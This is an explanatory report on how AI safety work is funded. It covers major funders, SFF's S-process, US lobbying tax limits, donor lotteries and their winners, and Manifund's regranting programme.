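# Small-donor, regranting and crowdfunding mechanisms for AI safety

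## Who pays for AI safety work, and what they leave unfunded

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Outside the AI companies, it depends heavily on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from a few very wealthy people. Several mechanisms let less wealthy people take part. In a donor lottery, donors pool their gifts, and one donor, drawn at random with odds proportional to their gift, decides where the whole pool goes. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen expert, who alone decides which grants to make from it. Crowdfunding and public fundraisers collect gifts directly for a single project or organisation. A small donor here means a person who gives their own money, usually tens to tens of thousands of dollars a year, without staff to advise them.

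Small donations are tiny compared with large funders' grants, so the case for them rests on their paying for work that large funders do not. Whether small donors could sustain advocacy and independent research that large funders or governments avoid depends first on what those funders pay for and why they leave the rest unfunded.

### The main funders

The most complete public overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which one author compiles and regularly revises for Manifund, an online platform where people post grant proposals in public. The figures here come from the November 1, 2026 edition.

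| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who can give through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) | $409M | $1B | donors of over $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | nobody |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to major donors) | $60M | $200M | donors of over $100,000 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | not seeking gifts |
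| Astralis Foundation (pools over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100M | donors who meet its gift policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | no stated route |
| Lightcone Commons (shared platform for funders) | $0 | $45M | donors of roughly $50,000 upward |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | no formal route |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | nobody |
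| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | about $0 | $11M | no stated route |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German foundation) | no figure | about $10M | co-funders, by arrangement |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | anyone |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | anyone |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient at 72 percent of the first total and 54 percent of the second. These totals are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, not AI alone. Some money is counted twice, because the Long-Term Future Fund passed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from a public database that omits some of Coefficient's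 largest recent grants.

The author also revised these estimates between August and November 2026, raising SFF's expected figure from $30 million to $64 million and cutting Longview's from $350 million to $200 million.

An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's public prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The last column of the table is consistent with this. Only Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund are clearly open to a person with $500 to give. Together they expect to distribute $12 million in 2026, well under one percent of the column's total, and much of that $12 million comes from large donors.

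Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they have given away more than $4 billion across all causes. The foundation holds about $10 billion more, and Moskovitz personally has about $11 billion.

### How SFF divides its money

SFF recruits part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, rather than keeping a large staff of grant officers. The Recommenders advise a Funder, and until 2026 the only Funder was Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

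The method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each Recommender states a marginal utility function for each application, which gives the value of a further dollar at each level of funding. Software can then allocate a budget a little at a time, always to the application where the next dollar is worth most.

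Suppose a Recommender values the first dollar to organisation A at 10 and the first dollar to organisation B at 6, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $300,000. With $200,000 to spend, the software gives A the first $120,000, at which point A's next dollar is also worth 6. It then splits the remaining $80,000 in a way that keeps the two values equal, ending with $150,000 for A and $50,000 for B, where the next dollar to either is worth 5. The Funder similarly draws a curve for how much he values deferring to each Recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts.

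The arithmetic is much the same with several funders. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for SFF, describes funders taking turns. Each gives to the best opportunity left on their own list, and they split the cost where their preferences overlap. He concedes that a participant could manipulate this somewhat, but says the others would notice.

An applicant in this system can do well if one Recommender strongly supports it, even if most don't. In 2025 SFF ran three panels: a Main Track with six Recommenders, and Freedom and Fairness Tracks with three each. The whole $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp, which trains newcomers to the field, came from the Freedom Track. A committee that decided by majority vote might well have turned it down.

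SFF resembles the small-donor mechanisms in two further ways. Around forty people, called Speculators, each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from which they approve fast grants outside the main timetable, which is effectively regranting. Since 2025, SFF has also given part of its money as matching pledges, which are promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Of the $34.33 million it recommended that year, $9.71 million took this form, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars per outside dollar. Applicants who accepted a pledge instead of a plain grant got a boost in the software's ranking. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, was recommended for $1.133 million, of which SFF had already paid $205,000 and the remaining $928,000 depended on gifts from other people. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025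 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors to use, what its Recommenders would have funded beyond Tallinn's money.

Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated $20 million to $40 million for all of its 2026 rounds together. By mid-October the main round alone stood at $63.13 million across 115 grants, revised down from $64.58 million, and three smaller themed rounds had yet to report. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million, about what he gave in 2025. The growth came from a second Funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied the other $29.03 million.

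### Small and urgent grants

Evaluating a $30,000 request takes a funder nearly as much work as evaluating a $3 million one, because someone must still read the proposal, call the applicant and check the references. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety. To grant $1 billion a year, they would each have to place an average of more than $13 million. Coefficient makes some grants as small as $12,000, but its 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The average Manifund project in 2026 received about $42,000.

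Good small grants are also hard for funders to find. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Lightcone Commons founder Oliver Habryka argues that many of the most effective grants are small, that information about applicants is scattered across the internet, and that outsiders can rarely tell how much more money an organisation could use. Funders can also be too slow. Coefficient promises decisions on its open calls within three months, but a researcher whose salary runs out in three weeks can't wait that long.

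Failing to make a small grant can be a serious mistake. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) reports that in 2023 four people working through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation to which Coefficient granted $160 million. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and one success is weak evidence about the average small grant.

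Better evidence of unmet demand comes from grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund that gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026. It received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and it funded 33 projects. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main sources of small grants, had shrunk. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work.

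However, large funders can close much of this gap without small donors if they pay someone else to examine applications. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot, along with money to support them. By November BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000, and decisions took five days on average. The case for small donors is weakest here, except where they personally know an applicant and a grant officer does not.

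### Recipients that a main funder avoids

Some applicants go unfunded because the funder has decided against them on principle, which hiring more staff would not change. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several categories of work, partly to limit damage to its reputation from its grantees' conduct and views. Coefficient chooses grants with Good Ventures' money, so it must follow such decisions even when its own staff rate the work highly. For example, it cannot support Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

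The effect goes well beyond the lost grant because so few other funders exist. One evaluator in SFF's 2024 round guessed that organisations in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as the rest of the field did.

SFF was the natural place for such applicants to turn, but its 2026 round had restrictions too. Manifund reports that the organisation administering the round declined to process some applications that SFF's evaluators had recommended. Ethan Ashkie, the organisation's chief executive, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The organisation has since said that it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame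 public discussion of AI. On October 3 SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable.

Even if these particular judgments are right, controversial applicants face a difficulty. Moskovitz now supplies 46 percent of SFF's main round as well as most of Coefficient's budget, so the two funders are less separate than they were in 2025. This may help applicants, since SFF's Recommenders might direct his money to places that Coefficient would not. But applicants refused by Moskovitz's foundation now have fewer places to get a second opinion.

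### Lobbying and US tax law

Some refusals are due to tax law rather than anyone's opinion of the applicant. US law classifies nonprofits by the section of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts them from income tax, and two categories matter here.

Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, including research institutes and private foundations. Donors may deduct gifts to them from taxable income. In return the statute lets "no substantial part" of a charity's activities consist of attempts to influence legislation, and it flatly forbids a charity to take part in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office. Since "substantial" is vague, section 501(h) lets most public charities opt for a fixed scale instead. A charity that opts in may spend on lobbying each year:

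- 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its spending on its exempt purposes,
- 15 percent of the next $500,000,
- 10 percent of the next $500,000,
- 5 percent of everything above that, up to a total allowance of $1 million.

At most a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. The Internal Revenue Service counts bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils as legislation, but not the decisions of executive agencies or courts. A charity may therefore press an agency for stricter rules on AI without using any of its allowance.

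Section 501(c)(4) covers social welfare organisations. They may lobby without limit to further their purpose and take part in election campaigns as long as this is not their primary activity. Donors cannot deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions.

The rules are tighter for private foundations and donor-advised funds, where rich people keep their charitable money. Section 4945 puts a 20 percent tax on whatever a private foundation spends on lobbying, including grants earmarked for it, and a further tax on managers who knowingly approve the spending. A foundation may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its own limits. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. Section 4966 taxes payments from such an account to anyone but an ordinary public charity, unless the charity holding the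 account makes sure the money serves charitable purposes and takes responsibility for how the recipient spends it. Most charities that hold these accounts refuse to pay 501(c)(4) organizations. The section also taxes any payment to an individual, which is one reason independent researchers so often need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and passes it on to them.

The law lets large donors fund as much lobbying as they like, but only with money they have not yet put into a foundation or a donor-advised fund. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Tallinn himself as the source of a recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation. Roughly half of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune lies outside their foundation, and Forbes India includes lobbying among the ways they try to influence AI companies through their grants.

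The charitable deduction is worth a great deal to someone with a high income who itemises deductions. Most American households take the standard deduction instead, and since 2026 they can deduct at most $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly. For small donors in these households, giving to a 501(c)(4) organisation costs little or nothing more than giving the same amount to a charity.

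### Independence from a single patron

An organisation that gets four fifths of its income from one donor has to consider that donor's views even if the donor never voices them. The organisation may have to close if the donor stops giving. When it argues for regulation, its opponents can describe it as one billionaire's project.

The problem is worse in AI safety because some funders have a financial interest in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of a company that safety advocates want to restrain. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they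 invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy.

These measures address conflicts of interest but not the concentration of funding, since a patron with no shares in any AI company can still stop giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) addresses concentration through its matching pledges, and it lists recipients' independence among the program's goals. But a matching pledge pays out only if others give, so it helps organisations that already have other donors or can find them before the offer expires.

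### What governments pay for

Public money partly solves the problem of dependence on a few patrons for technical research. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so its grants are not wholly independent of the AI industry. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI. Its current call offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year and accepts applications only from US universities, which excludes researchers without an institution.

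Neither programme funds campaigns to change government policy, and the general rules on public grants would not allow it. US federal cost rules bar universities and nonprofits from using federal awards to try to influence legislation. The British government's standard grant terms exclude paid lobbying of Parliament or ministers. A group campaigning for a moratorium on training larger models, or for a licensing law that the government opposes, has to raise the money for its campaign privately.

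## Donor lotteries

The work of checking a proposal deters large funders from making small grants, and it is an even bigger problem for small donors. Someone who spends forty hours deciding where to give $1,000 has probably used time worth more than the gift. They can also choose only among projects that already ask the public for money, since nobody draws up a plan for a new organisation in the hope of receiving $1,000.

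In 2016 Carl Shulman, a researcher in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time), proposed the donor lottery to get around this. The winner would have enough money to justify the forty hours, and everyone else could skip them. A donor lottery raises no new money, but it could temporarily turn a few small donors into medium-sized funders of AI safety who don't depend on Moskovitz or Tallinn.

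### How the first lottery worked

Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran the first lottery over the winter of 2016–17. Entrants paid their gifts into Christiano's donor-advised fund, and each received a range of numbers proportional in size to their gift. According to *Donor lottery details* (Christiano, 2017), 18 people paid in a total of $45,650, in sums from $100 to $5,050. Together, their ranges covered every number from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775, all the values that ten hexadecimal digits can take.

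The winning number came from the randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Each entry carries a time stamp, a signature and a code computed from the previous entry, so not even NIST could alter an old value without detection. Christiano announced in advance that the lottery would use the value from noon Pacific time on January 15, 2017. He also published a similar code computed from the lottery's terms, so that any later change to the wording would be detectable. The first ten hexadecimal digits of the noon value equaled 55,689,239,567 in decimal. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had given $5,050, won because he held the numbers up to about 121.6 billion.

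The first winner's prize was the right to recommend grants from the fund. The charity that held the account could legally have ignored his recommendations, and he had only Christiano's reputation as a guarantee that Christiano would pass them on. The legal limits on donor-advised funds also kept him from supporting election campaigns, individuals or, in practice, most lobbying groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that ran the lottery from the second draw, warned winners that it was likely to be wary of riskier grants. It offered American and British winners their own donor-advised funds instead, but these would have had the same legal limits. Lotteries were therefore a poor way, from the start, to fund the political work that large funders avoid.

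Christiano had originally promised a pot of $100,000 however much came in, with each $1,000 buying a one percent chance of winning. He would have made up any shortfall himself and held the unsold numbers, a role that later organisers called the backstop funder. With entries of $45,650, he would have had a 54 percent chance of keeping control of the entrants' gifts and a 46 percent chance of having to add $54,350 of his own. In return for taking this risk, he meant to hold back one percent of the pot for a charity of his choice, leaving the winner $99,000. In the end he cut the pot to the sum collected, which removed his risk, so he dropped the charge. He also offered the winner a double-or-nothing bet to get closer to $100,000.

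The fund's account did not accept contributions under $5,000, so Christiano arranged donation swaps for smaller entrants. For example, if he already planned to give $100,000 to a charity, an entrant could give that charity $500, and he would reduce his own gift by $500 and leave that money in the pot.

Later lotteries kept the beacon and the proportional tickets but set more formal deadlines. For the draw on January 31, 2024, entries closed on January 10 and payments were due by January 24, according to Giving What We Can. That charity, which asks people to pledge part of their income, ran the lottery in its last years.

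### The arithmetic

If a donor contributes *g* to a pot of *P*, they win with probability *g*/*P* and then direct the whole pot. The expected sum they direct is therefore (*g*/*P*) × *P* = *g*, the same amount they would have directed without the lottery. If the winner spends *h* hours on research, each entrant's expected research time is only *h* × *g*/*P* hours.

Giving What We Can (2024) advertised the lottery with the example of a $1,000 gift in a $100,000 pot, which has a 1% chance of winning. If the winner does 40 hours of research, a $1,000 donor's expected research time is 24 minutes. A hundred such donors would need 4,000 hours in total to research their gifts as carefully on their own.

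Suppose a donor's time is worth $50 an hour. Forty hours of research then cost $2,000, so a donor with $1,000 should do the research only if it would make the gift do more than three times as much good. For someone directing $100,000, the same research is worthwhile if it improves the result by more than 2 percent. Even donors who would do no research after winning, and would split the pot the way they had meant to split their $1,000, do no worse in expectation by entering the lottery, and 99 times in 100 they don't have to decide where to give.

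Shulman argues that entrants generally needn't worry about one another's taste in charities. In his example, ten people put in $10,000 each. You have a nine in ten chance that your $10,000 goes to someone else's choice, and a one in ten chance that $90,000 of other people's money goes to yours. Both come to $9,000 on average, so nobody expects to subsidise anybody else. The exception is a co-entrant who would do active harm, and more harm per dollar with a larger sum.

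The backstop funder breaks even in the same way. In the last lottery, 21 donors paid $108,578 towards a pot of $200,000. The funder had a 54.3 percent chance of having to add $91,422 and a 45.7 percent chance of keeping the $108,578, so its expected loss and expected gain were both $49,632. The main drawback for the funder is that it has to keep the money available, and the money may run out at a bad time. A donor could make a similar gamble at roulette, but the casino would keep a cut.

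The case for donor lotteries assumes that the last dollars of a large grant do at least as much good as the first. Shulman pointed out that an organisation with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a one in ten chance of $100,000. The difficulty is greater when several supporters enter at once. If a campaign group lives on $10,000 a year from each of ten people, and all ten put their gifts into a $1 million lottery instead, the group has a 10% chance of receiving ten years' income and a 90% chance of getting nothing from them and closing, even though its expected income is unchanged. Shulman therefore advised against lotteries for donors who provide a large part of a small recipient's income, and suggested that a cause's own supporters hold a lottery among themselves. He recommended that other donors aim for pots of $50,000 to $500,000.

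### What the winners funded

The table adds the 2017 draw to the sixteen pots listed in Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*.

| Draw | Pots | Known winners |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave |
| January 2019 | $500,000; $100,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo ($500,000); no entrant won the other |
| January 2020 | $500,000; $100,000 | an entrant in each |
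| January 2021 | $500,000; $100,000; $20,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois ($500,000) |
| January 2022 | $2 million; $500,000; $100,000 | two entrants, $2.5 million between them |
| January 2023 | $2 million; $500,000; $100,000 | — |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | — |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | an anonymous entrant |

The sixteen pots from 2018 onward total $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) puts the winnings at $4.7 million. The remaining $2.7 million or so must be pots that the backstop funder won. Among the pots without a known winner, only the $2 million pot of January 2023 is large enough to account for most of that amount.

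Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to give away his $45,650. In October 2017 he taught at two workshops near Prague and was impressed by the volunteers from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism who organised them. Their director had been working almost full time for very little pay and had just left for a paid job. He gave the association $25,000, enough to employ someone for a year. In April 2020 a colleague told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that offered governments forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic. The project was deciding how many forecasters and software engineers to hire, and he thought grantmakers with fixed calendars might take much longer to commit. He gave it the remaining $23,500, which included almost $3,000 of investment gains.

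Telleen-Lawton (2020) wrote in *Donor Lottery Debrief* that with about $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With $46,000, he looked for projects that would act differently because of his money. This slowed him down, since he was no longer content to support well-known groups that larger funders seemed to be looking after anyway. He thought he had missed at least $5,000 in further gains by investing the money carelessly. He believed his biggest mistake was not telling people he had money to give. Neither recipient knew he was looking until he or a friend came across them.

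Adam Gleave, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described his decision in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), which became the model for later winners. He wrote it mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he had chosen still needed money. One of his grants went to ALLFED, a then very new organisation that works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

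Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, had far more to give than either of them. He had expected to spend most of his $500,000 on reducing risks to the long-term future or on effective altruism's own organisations. Instead, as Rheingans-Yoo (2020) explained in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, he gave $165,000 to the European and Asian branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for meat. The pandemic then changed his plans. Rheingans-Yoo's *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* (2020) lists four more grants:

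- $100,000 to Fast Grants, which made rapid grants for research on Covid-19,
- $80,000 to COVID-END, which tried to stop researchers from reviewing the same evidence twice,
- $15,000 to a fund for handwashing stations and similar projects in poor countries,
- $6,400 to a consultant who was advising donors on the pandemic.

Almost two years after the draw, he had granted $366,400 and still held $133,600. He wished he had started sooner and had given everything left over to Fast Grants while it was still raising money. Like Telleen-Lawton, he regretted not calling for proposals as soon as he won.

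The two donor lottery winners of January 2022 had more to spend than all earlier winners combined. *Donor lotteries*, a wiki article on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites reports by other winners but none by these two.

### How much reached AI safety

Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo together directed $414,900, about nine percent of what all winners have directed since 2017. None of it went directly to AI safety work. The closest grant was $25,000 to the Czech association, which later helped organise the Human-aligned AI Summer School and an AI safety research programme. Telleen-Lawton believed that without his gift the association would have needed at least eight more months to hire anyone, and that the time gained made it easier to raise money elsewhere. His estimate rests on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the association's leaders, so it comes from the donor and the recipient.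 If they are even roughly right, this is still a good result for about half of a $45,650 pot.

Rheingans-Yoo stayed away from the field for two reasons. Rich donors who knew the main organisations were already funding it, and he expected people with new cryptocurrency fortunes to join them. They did, the most prominent being the founder of the exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Rheingans-Yoo also lived far from San Francisco and London, where most of the people whose work he would have had to judge were based. Telleen-Lawton, who lived and worked in the Bay Area, thought this had made him much more likely to hear of good projects that larger donors had missed, although both projects he funded were based elsewhere.

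There were plenty of applicants. When Telleen-Lawton announced in August 2020 that he was looking for more gifts of this size, AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Support, which helped people start careers in the field, both replied that they needed money. When Rheingans-Yoo opened a call for proposals that December, AI Safety Support asked him for $30,000 to $60,000. Large funders find small, early grants like these expensive to make, but a lottery winner could have made them after a few days' work.

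But lotteries were always a minor source of such grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. That is more than two and a half times what lottery winners directed to all causes in seven years.

### Random winners or fund managers

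Critics of lotteries think that pooled funds work better. Like a lottery, a fund spares small donors the research, but it chooses its managers for their judgement rather than at random. Managers also improve with practice, while each new lottery winner has to learn from scratch. One critic doubted that a random entrant could beat a fund manager after a week's work and thought it would take about 500 hours. At $50 an hour, that time would cost $25,000, an eighth of a $200,000 pot.

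Defenders reply that the winner can still give the pot to a fund. Someone who would otherwise have given to the fund loses nothing by entering, and gains the chance to do something better if an opportunity turns up. This is correct in terms of expected value, but it assumes that winners know when they lack the expertise to choose grants well, and people who have just won $500,000 may feel that passing it to a fund would waste the win. The organisers tried to reduce that pressure by letting winners stay anonymous and putting them in touch with experienced grantmakers. Rheingans-Yoo considered giving part of his pot to the Long-Term Future Fund, but decided against it because he found the fund's grants as hard to assess as the organisations themselves.

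He also answered the critics by arguing that an amateur can improve on the experts' allocation without matching their expertise, as long as most of the money still follows a full evaluation. Suppose that ten features of a charity determine how much good it does, and that other donors have studied five of them carefully and guessed at the rest. An outsider who studies just one of the neglected features, and finds it better than everyone assumed, has reason to give more without knowing anything about the other nine. He guessed that about 20 percent of the money could safely be given this way. The argument works for the Good Food Institute, which professional evaluators had rated highly for years. It is of little use for a new AI safety group that nobody has evaluated, because there is no expert estimate to correct.

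Lottery winners may not have been much freer than fund managers to back controversial work. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers complained of friction over such grants, and lottery winners also had to make their grants through a charity that had similar worries.

Lotteries may also waste the knowledge of the people who lose. Eighteen donors entered the first one, but the money went to two recipients that one man found. How much this matters depends on what the other seventeen would have funded. Supporters say that little would have been lost because most small donors give to well-established charities, and they advise anyone who knows of an unusual project that nobody else will fund to fund it directly. They also recommend keeping part of one's giving outside the lottery, although a donor who holds back a few hundred dollars may not think very hard about where to send it. With enough entrants,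 there would be many winners with a variety of views, but the lottery never grew that large.

The advice to fund unusual projects directly makes lotteries largely irrelevant to the question of who could pay for work that large funders refuse. Supporters of such work tend to know it personally, and the work may depend on them for most of its income. Even Shulman thought a lottery was a bad idea under those two conditions.

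Finally, most entrants never see any result from their gift. A person who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot every year for forty years has a 67 percent chance of never winning. They lose nothing in expectation, and what other winners do with their money doesn't affect the entrant's odds. But people who never choose a recipient don't get practice at choosing, and they may lose interest. The winner's report could make up for some of this by showing the other entrants how their money was used and what resulted, but critics noted in the lottery's last years that no winner since Rheingans-Yoo had published a full report.

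Some supporters did not want to press winners for reports, because an obligation to write one might put people off entering or push winners towards choices that are easy to defend in public. One supporter guessed that winners could do two to ten times as much good by backing projects that institutions would not. If so, requiring winners to justify every grant as an institution does would lose much of that extra good, but the few published results can't confirm such an estimate.

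### The end of the lottery

The large pots needed a large donor to back them. Shulman backed the pots drawn in January 2020 from discretionary funds he controlled at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and by January 2022 there was enough backing for a $2 million pot, four times the upper end of the range he had recommended. The backstop funder of the previous years withdrew before the January 2024 draw. *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* said only that the decision had nothing to do with the lottery itself. The lottery shrank from three pots worth $2.6 million a year earlier to one of $100,000, and Giving What We Can appealed for new backstop funders.

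Giving What We Can held its last draw, for $200,000, on January 29, 2025. In April 2025 it announced that it was dropping the lottery and nine other projects to concentrate on persuading people to take its giving pledge. It offered its software and advice to any successor and was in early talks with the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, the group of pooled funds that had previously run the lottery.

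A smaller lottery would not need a backstop funder. If the 21 entrants in the last draw had pooled their donations, as the first eighteen did, the winner would have had $108,578 to direct, still plenty to justify forty hours of research. When a donor asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that winter, the only suggestion was that people organise one themselves.

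## Regranting at Manifund

In regranting, someone chooses an expert to spend the money, which avoids the objection that the winner of a donor lottery may know little about the field. The Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the exchange FTX, gave out about $100 million in six months of 2022, partly through regranting. After FTX collapsed, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the fund, suggested that Manifund run a similar programme and introduced it to a willing donor. Manifund had built its site to test a market in charitable projects. According to *What happened to impact markets*, a retrospective on Manifund's early years, the staff had time to spare because the first projects needed six months to produce results.

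Manifund has run its regranting programme every year since 2023. Its experts can make grants quickly and support people large funders have never heard of. Whether the programme gives small donors any power depends on who funds the experts' budgets.

### From deposit to payment

The grant that started Timaeus shows how the process works. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls D. D wanted to give about $1.5 million through experts they chose themselves, and gave the money to the 501(c)(3) charity that operates Manifund before anyone had chosen who would receive grants. D nominated five regrantors, each with a budget of up to about $400,000. One was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

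Jesse Hoogland then posted a proposal on Manifund's site. He and his colleagues wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding neural networks by studying how structure forms inside them during training. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and knew the work of others on the team. Manifund records that Hubinger gave $100,000 and publicly explained why he thought the team could do the work. Three regrantors with smaller budgets, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, then brought the total to $143,200.

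Legally, a regrantor only recommends a grant. Manifund's staff check that it is genuine, lawful and within the charity's mission. They can veto it for any reason, but expect to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Once they approve the grant, they credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

As fiscal sponsor, Manifund also handles the grant agreement and the bank transfer, so a donor-advised fund can send money to an independent researcher through it.

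At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. By 2025, Manifund said it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation in urgent cases. Neither figure includes the time a regrantor takes to find the recipient.

### Fees and conflicts of interest

Manifund asks large donors to add 5 percent for its running costs, so a donor who puts $100,000 into regrantors' budgets pays another $5,000. The charge is low partly because its regrantors were unpaid, at least in 2023. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspected that this had created bad incentives.

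By March 2025, Manifund let regrantors fund projects they advised or were otherwise involved in, but only in certain circumstances and after a stricter review. It generally did not let them pay their own salaries. Manifund published the regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons for every grant, and sent applicants who needed confidentiality to other funders.

These rules still permit some odd grants. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his regranting budget for a publication the center was developing, which launched as AI Frontiers with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund employee Jesse Richardson considered the money reasonably spent but saw no point in using regranting for it. A donor who admires the center can give to it directly, while a donor who gives Hendrycks a budget presumably wants him to find other people's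 projects. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, saying that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant of $190,000 would be a fairer example. That grant paid for a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, which researchers now use to test whether they can make a model forget it.

Manifund had its own conflict of interest at the start. D nominated the regrantors with large budgets, but Manifund's staff chose the others and included themselves. Chen and Weinberg, a married couple and the only two people working on the site, each received $50,000 to give away. Commenters objected that Weinberg had no grantmaking experience. She agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said making real grants had shown her what to fix on the site. One commenter thought $10,000 would have taught her as much. Manifund's team said it had told D about the arrangement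 beforehand.

### The size of the grants

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists every regrant. In July 2026 it showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023, totaling $5.1 million. The mean grant was about $15,400. Several regrantors often support the same project, so the mean total per project was higher, at about $25,400.

Manifund's 2025 regranting cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The mean grant was just under $14,000, but the median was about $6,500 because a few large grants made up much of the total.

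| Size of grant, 2025 cycle | Number | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 54 | $881,000 | 44% |
| Under $10,000 | 82 | $257,000 | 13% |

Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. More than half came from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda and Joel Becker, who was then at the AI evaluation group METR, together directed about $800,000, or 40 percent of the cycle's total. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants that averaged less than $6,000, several of them for conference travel.

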